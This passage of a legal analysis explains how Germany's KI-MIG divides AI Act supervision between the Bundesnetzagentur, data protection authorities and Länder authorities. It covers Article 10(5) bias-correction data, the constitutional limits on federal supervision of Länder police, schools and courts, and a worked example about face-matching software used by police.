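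The Bundesnetzagentur supervises both companies under the AI Act. Under the GDPR, the Bavarian authority for the private sector supervises the software company, and the Hamburg authority supervises the retailer. The BfDI is not involved because it mainly supervises federal bodies.

A rejected applicant can complain to the Bundesnetzagentur's central complaints office. Under § 8(2), the office also forwards the complaint to any fundamental rights body whose remit it concerns. The KI-MIG requires the office to tell the applicant about a transfer to another market surveillance authority, but not about one to a fundamental rights body. The applicant may do better to complain to a data protection authority as well, because the GDPR obliges that authority to look into the complaint and report the outcome. The AI Act only requires market surveillance authorities to take complaints into account in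 their work.

The Bundesnetzagentur would examine whether the software company looked for bias in its data and did enough to correct it. The Bavarian authority would examine whether the company was allowed to use the health data. Both would then consider Article 10(5), which in the AI Act's 2024 text lets providers of high-risk systems exceptionally process sensitive data if this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. This applies only if other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be good enough. The provider must restrict access to the sensitive data, may not pass them on and must delete them once it has corrected the bias.

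Either authority could argue that it should decide whether synthetic data would have been good enough. The decision is partly technical, because someone has to test whether the correction still works, and the Bundesnetzagentur may well have the better engineers for that. It also depends on how much precision a company must give up to protect people's privacy, which data protection authorities weigh all the time.

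The BfDI believed that only the data protection authorities have the right to interpret Article 10(5), and she wanted this written into the law, as it is for Article 59. She cited a joint opinion by the EU's data protection bodies that covers both Article 10(5) and a possible successor, Article 4a. The European Commission had proposed this new article in the Digital Omnibus, and it would also cover AI systems that are not high-risk.

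The KI-MIG, as printed in the Bundesgesetzblatt, does not make the data protection authorities responsible for Article 10(5). The Bundesnetzagentur can argue that § 2(1) makes it responsible for the whole AI Act, and that the Bundestag made an exception only for Article 59. The Bavarian authority can reply that it cannot decide its GDPR case without applying Article 10(5), because that rule determines whether the company was allowed to use the health data. Both arguments are sound, so both authorities will probably apply Article 10(5).

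If the Bavarian authority decides first that synthetic data would have been enough, it can order the company to delete the health data. The Bundesnetzagentur may disagree, but under the *Meta* judgment it cannot treat the use of the data as lawful. It can still require the company to correct the bias another way, or to withdraw the program if that proves impossible. The company would have to comply with both authorities' orders, but the orders would not contradict each other.

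The case is harder if the Bundesnetzagentur acts first, considers the health data necessary and orders the company to correct the bias with them. § 9(2) should reveal the disagreement before the order is issued, and the Court requires consultation on doubtful data protection questions. If the Bavarian authority doesn't reply within a reasonable time, the Bundesnetzagentur can proceed, but the Bavarian authority keeps its own powers and could prohibit the processing a few months later.

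No one has the power to settle such a dispute between the two authorities. The coordination centre can bring them together but cannot instruct either. The company would have to go to court, normally to the administrative court in Cologne over the Bundesnetzagentur's order and to the one in Ansbach over the Bavarian authority's. The authorities could avoid much of this by agreeing on deadlines and who examines what, which the KI-MIG allows but does not require.

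## Who supervises AI used by state police, schools and courts?

Each Land decides which authority supervises the AI that its police, schools and courts use. The federal government first planned to give this work to the Bundesnetzagentur, but dropped this plan after objections that it would breach the constitution. The Bundesrat criticised the new solution because the Länder now had to build and pay for supervision that the Bundesrat wanted to centralise.

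### Why the Länder normally enforce the law

The Basic Law, Germany's constitution, leaves state functions to the Länder unless it says otherwise (Article 30). The Länder also carry out federal laws, unless the Basic Law allows a federal authority to do so (Article 83). The AI Act is an EU law, not a federal one, but the federal government assumes that the same principle applies.

One exception is Article 87(3), which lets the federation set up national authorities, or give new tasks to existing ones such as the Bundesnetzagentur, for subjects on which it may legislate. Article 74(1) no. 11 gives the federation power over economic law, which covers companies that sell or use AI, but schools and most policing are matters for the Länder.

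### The objection to the September 2025 draft

The digital ministry's draft made the Bundesnetzagentur responsible for high-risk AI in Länder authorities too. A federal agency would have checked, for example, the exam-marking software in a Bavarian state school. The Datenschutzkonferenz called this a clear breach of the Basic Law, for these reasons:

1. The Länder carry out laws unless the Basic Law provides for a federal authority. German product safety law follows this pattern, and the AI Act is a form of product safety law.
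2. Under Article 87(3), the Bundesnetzagentur can receive a task only if the federation may legislate on the subject.
3. The draft relied on the federation's power over economic law. This power covers a Land body that develops AI for a market. It does not cover a police force or school authority that develops a system for its own purposes or uses one in its work, because neither is taking part in a market.
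4. Such use therefore falls under police or school law, on which only the Länder may legislate, and the Bundesnetzagentur cannot supervise it.

Suppose a Land's police force writes a program for analysing seized phones. It is acting on a market if it sells licences to police forces abroad, but doing police work if only its own officers use the program. To supervise that police work, the Bundesnetzagentur would have had to examine difficult questions of Land law.

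The argument is convincing for schools and preventive police work. It is weaker for courts and criminal investigations, because Article 74(1) no. 1 lets the federation legislate on criminal law and court procedure, and state police investigate crimes under a federal code. The federation might therefore have been able to justify supervising some of this AI. But police often use the same software to prevent and investigate crimes, so a split between the two would have been hard to apply.

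Hamburg's government made the same objection and added another. The federation may use its power over economic law only where a national rule is necessary, for example to preserve legal or economic unity. Hamburg argued that preserving unity could not justify the draft, which already divided AI supervision among many product and financial authorities. This second objection is less persuasive, since uniform supervision can be necessary in one field even if it is not in another.

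Hamburg thought that a central authority might be better in the long term, but that it would require a treaty between the federation and the Länder or a change to the Basic Law. The government of Hessen (Hesse), by contrast, fully accepted the draft's reasons for rejecting the alternatives.

### What § 2(6) covers

The federal government gave way in its bill of February 2026. Under § 2(6), authorities named by Land law supervise the AI that public bodies of the Länder supply or use. The government later said it had considerable constitutional doubts about letting a federal authority supervise this AI.

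The bill gave the Länder more than the Datenschutzkonferenz's argument required. § 2(6) also applies when a Land body supplies AI to others, although the Datenschutzkonferenz had accepted that economic law can cover such market activity. This makes the rule simpler because nobody has to decide whether a police force is acting on a market.

The KI-MIG uses the Federal Data Protection Act's definition of public bodies, which includes municipalities, state universities and Länder courts. A private school is normally not a public body, so if it uses the same exam-marking software as a state school, the Bundesnetzagentur supervises it.

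The Länder run most courts. In these courts, the Land authority can check whether a legal research tool meets the AI Act's requirements, but it cannot review how a judge decided a case with the tool's help. The chamber is responsible for high-risk AI in federal courts, such as the Federal Court of Justice.

In its *Stellungnahme Referentenentwurf* (2026), the industry association KI Bundesverband criticised § 2(6) for fragmenting responsibilities. Its *Policy Prompt AI Act* (2026) warned start-ups of a "16-Länder problem" and gave AI for schools as an example. The problem is real, but the wording of § 2(6) limits it. A company that sells software to schools is not a public body, so the Bundesnetzagentur probably remains its supervisor. The company can still lose customers in one Land if the authority there objects to how schools use its product.

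The Basic Law's division of powers also shaped the Bundestag's late amendments. The new register for high-risk AI in critical infrastructure is not mandatory for public bodies of the Länder, and the Bundestag's digital committee gave the division of powers as one reason for the register's limits.

### What the Bundesrat asked for

In its opinion of 27 March 2026, the Bundesrat called for central supervision across Germany. It noted that the Chancellor and the heads of the Länder governments had agreed in December 2025 to pool complex administrative tasks, including work under the AI Act. It feared that many Länder authorities would interpret the Act differently and examine the same systems several times. It was particularly concerned about the police, because disagreements or delays over their software could endanger public security.

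The table shows its main requests concerning the Länder and the answers from the Bundesregierung.

| Request | Government's reply | Result in the KI-MIG |
|---|---|---|
| Find a way to centralise supervision | Constitutional doubts about federal supervision of Länder bodies, but it would examine options as part of its modernisation agenda | Supervision stays with the Länder |
| Let Länder transfer their supervision to a federal authority by treaty | Under examination | No such rule |
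| Let one Land's authority assess shared tax software for all | Under examination | No such rule |
| Study a binding system in which one authority checks for all | Refused, because the Bundesnetzagentur cannot decide for a Land authority | No such system |
| Start § 2(6) twelve months later | Refused, because the Bundesnetzagentur would have been responsible in the meantime | § 2(6) applied immediately |
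| Pay the Länder's costs | Refused, because the Länder pay for their own tasks | No compensation |

The Bundesrat's wish for central supervision is consistent with the earlier constitutional objection, because a Land might be able to hand over the task voluntarily even if the federation cannot take it over by an ordinary law. Handing it over by treaty would still be legally risky. In 2007, the Federal Constitutional Court ruled against job centres that municipalities ran jointly with the federal employment agency. It held that the federation and the Länder cannot merge their administrative powers, even by agreement, unless the Basic Law provides for this. The ruling does not settle whether a Land could transfer the task completely, because a complete transfer would keep responsibilities clearer than the joint job centres did. A constitutional amendment made the job centres possible in 2010,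 and the Bundesrat suggested that an amendment could also help with AI supervision.

The Länder could also set up a joint authority without the federation, as they have done for gambling with the regulator in Halle. The Bundesregierung had not finished examining whether one Land's authority can make binding AI assessments for the others. It said the answer depended mainly on the Länder's own organisational law.

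Such an arrangement would be useful for tax software, for example. Under the KONSENS programme, one Land develops software that the tax offices of all the others use. The Bundesrat warned that up to 16 authorities could examine the same AI system. It proposed that the authority in the developing Land should decide for everyone, as long as the other Länder did not change the relevant functions. German tax law already has a similar rule for data protection, but the KI-MIG has no such rule, so the Länder authorities can reach different conclusions about identical tax software.

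The refusal to delay § 2(6) matters less than it did in March 2026, because the Digital Omnibus has since postponed most duties for Annex III systems. The Länder now have 16 months from the law's entry into force before those duties apply, rather than the 12 they wanted. However, some rules already apply, such as the AI Act's bans, and a Land without a competent authority cannot rely on the Bundesnetzagentur to enforce them against its public bodies.

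### The dispute over costs

The government estimated that, besides their yearly costs, the Länder and their municipalities would have one-time costs of €28,000, which averages €1,750 per Land. The Bundesrat called this figure unrealistic because the Länder would need new staff, IT changes and more extensive record-keeping.

The Bundesrat also criticised the method behind the estimate, which was based on surveys of the Länder in October 2025 and January 2026. It said the deadlines had been too short for reliable answers. The Bundesregierung replied that the Länder it had surveyed carried out 76.5 per cent of all Länder market surveillance. It had extrapolated from them to the other Länder and saw no concrete evidence that the result was wrong.

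The Bundesrat has the better argument on § 2(6). The 76.5 per cent refers to market surveillance in general. Länder authorities that check toys or machines already have inspectors and procedures, but supervising AI in schools and police forces is new. In October 2025, the published draft still gave that work to the Bundesnetzagentur, so the first survey can hardly have measured its cost to the Länder. The €28,000 is therefore doubtful, but the Bundesrat offered no figure of its own.

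The federal government has a stronger case for refusing to pay the Länder for this supervision. Under Article 104a(1) of the Basic Law, the federation and the Länder each generally pay for their own tasks. Since the Länder supervise their own public bodies, they bear the costs. According to the Bundestag, the AfD criticised the lack of compensation when it voted against the bill.

### Coordination without instructions

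The coordination centre can only advise the Länder authorities. The Bundesregierung attributes this limit to the constitutional ban on mixed administration, which generally requires the federation and the Länder to make their administrative decisions separately.

The Bundestag strengthened the centre by allowing it to offer training and publish recommendations for inspections on its own initiative, which partly meets the Bundesrat's request for help in building up expertise. The centre can also now set up a federal-Länder committee. According to the Bundestag's digital committee, this body should allow a non-binding exchange, particularly about specific cases. The SPD said that a trial run with authorities and companies had shown the need for more uniform interpretation.

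The federal-Länder committee brings together the market surveillance authorities and the authority responsible for the Cyber Resilience Act. A data protection authority therefore joins only if its Land names it as a market surveillance authority.

Each Land can also name a single contact point for the coordination centre and the central complaints office. The government's bill allowed this for supervision of Länder bodies, and the Bundestag extended it to media supervision. A contact point makes it easier to find the right authority in a Land that has several, but it has no power over those authorities.

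In a resolution adopted with the law, *Beschluss des Deutschen Bundestages* (2026), parliament said that Germany should continue to work towards a one-stop shop within the federal system, but did not explain how.

The evaluations required by § 19 could reopen the question. The government must complete the first by 29 January 2028 and the second by 29 July 2029, and report on both to the Bundestag. It must involve the federal and Länder data protection authorities in both evaluations, while a representative selection is enough for most other supervisors. The first deadline comes less than two months after most duties for police and school AI begin, so there will be more evidence on staffing and cooperation than on enforcement. The second evaluation can draw on about a year and a half of experience.

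### Which authority can a Land choose?

The KI-MIG does not specify which authority the Länder must name, and a Land can divide the work among several. For schools, a Land could choose an education authority or a general market surveillance office. For police and courts, Article 74(8) of the AI Act limits the choice to a data protection authority or an equally independent body.

The Land's data protection authority is the obvious choice for the police. It already supervises how they handle personal data, so the Land would not need to create another independent body, but the authority would need engineers and more money. A Land could also give its data protection authority all the work under § 2(6), which would avoid disputes over systems that several kinds of public bodies use.

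In Hesse, the Greens proposed a role for the Land's data protection commissioner before § 2(6) existed. Their 2025 bill, *Gesetz zur Anwendung von Künstlicher Intelligenz in der Verwaltung* (Hessischer Landtag), also provided for a public register of AI in the administration, but it was not a designation under the KI-MIG. The commissioner, Alexander Roßnagel, was among the experts at the hearing on 6 November 2025 (Hessischer Landtag, *Öffentliche mündliche Anhörung*, 2025).

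Each Land designates its authorities separately. Under § 6 of the KI-MIG, these authorities must send their contact details and a description of their tasks to the Bundesnetzagentur, which must publish them on its website.

### Example: one face-matching program, three police forces

Suppose that in 2028 the Federal Police and the police forces of two Länder buy the same program from a private company to compare faces in recorded video with photos of suspects. Land A has named its data protection authority as the AI supervisor for its police, while Land B has created a new AI authority.

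| Company or police force | AI Act supervisor | Data protection supervisor |
|---|---|---|
| The company that sells the program | The chamber | The authority responsible for the company |
| Federal Police | The chamber | BfDI |
| Police of Land A | Land A's data protection authority | The same authority |
| Police of Land B | Land B's new AI authority | Land B's data protection authority |

The authorities in both Länder must meet the conditions in Article 74(8), because the AI Act makes no distinction between federal and state police. § 2(6) does not mention these conditions, but a German law cannot remove them. Land A can rely on its data protection authority's existing independence. Land B has to give its new authority similar protection, including freedom from instructions and a separate budget. If it placed the authority under its interior ministry, which is also in charge of the police,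 a court could find the designation invalid.

Suppose Land A's authority finds that the program wrongly matches people with dark skin too often, and orders the police of Land A to stop using it until the company has fixed it. The chamber and Land B's authority consider the error rate acceptable, so the other two police forces keep using the program. The coordination centre can refer the case to the federal-Länder committee, but neither body can impose a common decision.

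Land A's authority would also have to share its findings with the chamber, which could order the company to improve the program. It is less clear whether Land A's authority could issue such an order itself. § 2(6) assigns it market surveillance in "cases" where a Land body uses AI, which could be read broadly to include the company's duties. A narrower reading that leaves those duties to the chamber is more practical, because the company would have one supervisor and wouldn't face conflicting orders about the same product.

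The authorities may also differ in how closely they can examine individual searches, because the exclusion in § 4(5) mentions only the chamber. Land B's AI authority could therefore argue that it may review individual searches by the Land's police, unless Land law says otherwise. The police could reply that market surveillance does not cover individual official acts. This dispute would matter less in Land A, where the data protection authority can already examine whether the police were allowed to process the images.
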